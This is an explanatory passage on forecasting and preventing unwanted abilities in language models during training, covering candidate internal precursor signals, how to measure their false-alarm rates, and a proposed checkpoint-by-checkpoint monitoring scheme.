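A signal can forecast an ability without causing it, as long as the two stay linked. But developers who want to prevent an ability need to know what it depends on. Copying Baherwani and colleagues' attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint made the ability appear sooner, which is good evidence that the patterns are a cause. They are not an early warning, though, because the researchers identified them from the first checkpoint that had the ability. The early collapse in effective rank comes long before a model learns a hard task, but nobody has shown that it contributes to learning the task.

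The previous-token head is the best-supported example of an internal precursor. It forms before copying, and Olsson and colleagues showed that building its contribution into the architecture makes in-context learning appear earlier in training. But copying is a simple ability with a known circuit, and in Pythia it appears after less than 1% of pretraining. Researchers know of no comparable precursor for most abilities that developers would want to watch for, such as planning a cyberattack.

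A developer who found a candidate precursor would still need to know its false-alarm rate. To measure this, Howe proposes training models that cannot acquire the ability, by removing the data it requires or changing the architecture. This took little compute for models with one or two layers, all of which Howe trained on one consumer graphics card. At large scale, developers would probably have to use smaller models and assume that the signal behaves the same way in the large one. They would also have to repeat the check after changing the training settings, and measure more often than most public checkpoints allow.

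The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the consequences of each. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work that used smaller models, or a partly trained version of the same model, to forecast whether a model will memorise a particular passage. If the forecast misses a case, developers could pay for a full training run and get a model that leaks private text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. If each alarm instead stopped an expensive run, developers would want far fewer false alarms.

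Barez and colleagues also describe how such monitoring might work. Developers would first set an acceptable range for a chosen signal, then measure it at each checkpoint, change the training if the signal leaves that range, and check whether the unwanted ability returns. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but no published system carries out all of them at scale.
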